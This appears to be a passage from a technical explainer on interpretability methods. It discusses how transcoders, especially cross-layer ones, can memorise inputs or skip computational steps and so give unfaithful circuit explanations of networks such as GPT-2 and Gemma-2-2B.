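λ and b are learned numbers. The original network does not treat p specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network computes.

The cause is the sparsity penalty, which rewards using fewer active features. The memorised solution needs only one active feature for p, instead of the three that the normal solution needs. Olah found that the extra feature requires both a repeated input and pressure for sparsity, and that the product of the two determines whether it forms.

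The transcoder's output is correct on p but differs from the original network's when the input changes. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and the memorising feature is the only one active near p. Its activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, which gives the correct output of 1 in each of the first three places. If the first input falls to 0.5, the feature's activation also falls to 0.5, and so do all three outputs. In the original network, only the first output would fall. A graph based on this transcoder would show each of the three outputs depending on two inputs that don't affect it in the original network.

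Olah's proposed remedy is to compare the transcoder's Jacobian, which shows how each output responds to each input, with the original network's. During training, the transcoder pays an additional penalty:

penalty = the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians

At p, the original Jacobian for the first three inputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Six entries are each wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating full Jacobians would take too much compute in practice, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

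This removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three inputs in p remained slightly distorted. The method may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder could learn to exploit it by adding features with large weights that are barely active, which would change its derivatives with little penalty. Matching the model's Jacobian exactly may also not be desirable. If the model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian includes small side effects of that sharing, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the results as very preliminary.

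Per-layer transcoders replace one layer at a time, so they have to match the model's activations after every step, which limits how far their computation can differ from the model's. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each step, in which case they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint because a feature can write to a later layer without going through the steps in between.

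### Skipping a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. True inputs are 1 and false ones are −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

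If a and b differ, either e or f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum counts how many of the two XORs are true, so i is 1 only if both are.

A cross-layer transcoder reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four activated when an XOR was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

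A graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, so it would predict that deleting e, f, g and h after the first layer has no effect on the answer. In the original network, deleting them always makes i zero. An experiment on the original would therefore reveal the error, which the reconstruction score does not reveal. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

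The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. If four features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths sum to 4. Writing to more layers from an already active feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features in later layers. If the transcoder instead has a fixed number of active features, there is no penalty for additional decoder vectors.

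Doing several steps at once usually takes many more features, however, which discourages the shortcut. A lookup table is easy to build for 16 possible inputs but impossible to build for every text a language model might read. The toy network shows that the shortcut can happen, and the penalty explains why it might, but neither shows how common it is in practice.

One possible fix is to measure the length of each decoder vector separately and add the lengths, so that writing to four layers is penalized four times as much as writing to one. The researchers hadn't tested this. Someone who tried it while training transcoders for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would then take less compute, but features could still take shortcuts across those few layers.

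### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. This pattern appeared in GPT-2 small, where the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in nearly the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the model's activations don't seem to explain the difference.

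They found a similar pattern in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive contributions to the top answer came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers. The experiment used 60 prompts according to the text, but 45 according to the figure caption. The transcoders were publicly available ones from different sources, so other differences in their training may partly explain the result.

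A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to place more of the work in early layers when later layers only repeat or strengthen a concept, but this is hard to tell apart from a real intermediate step. One proposed test is to block the connection between two layers in the original model. If the later layer only strengthens what is already there, the behaviour should persist, but if it needs the earlier layer's result, the behaviour should fail.

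Their most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one for forms of "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also responded on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 others. Suppressing it changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

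The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features. It traced the answer mostly to features for individual words in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text. The two graphs lead to different predictions for a licence with slightly altered wording, because general grammar should still apply to it and a memorised sequence might not.

The suppression experiment is fairly good evidence that the verb features matter on this prompt. But nobody knows the correct circuit, so the cross-layer graph could still be right about most of the computation, and the per-layer graph could contain steps that the model doesn't use. This example also doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for such examples after noticing that the two kinds of transcoder often gave different results. When Ameisen and colleagues compared general perturbations in their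 research model, both kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the response about equally well.

### Whether the route matters if the predictions are right

The toy network led to a dispute about what faithfulness should mean. One critic argued that an incorrect circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. On this view, the researchers should have tried inputs other than 1 and −1 and shown that the transcoder's answers differ from the network's. Another critic pointed out that a single layer can compute the same function, and asked whether it mattered that the transcoder had found the single-layer solution.

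The researchers replied that matching outputs is not enough, even on new inputs. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

Olah's emphasis is closer to the first critic's, since he mainly worries that a different mechanism may generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs. That is the relevant risk for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, and testing the transcoder on unusual inputs is a sensible way to check for it.

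The distinction matters more to someone who wants to monitor or change an intermediate step. A program that calculates 4 × 3 by repeated addition passes through 4 and 8 before it reaches 12. Changing the 8 to 9 makes the answer 13. A program that looks up 4 × 3 in a table never produces the 8, so someone who explained the first program as a table lookup would predict every unaltered answer correctly but have no reason to expect the 13.
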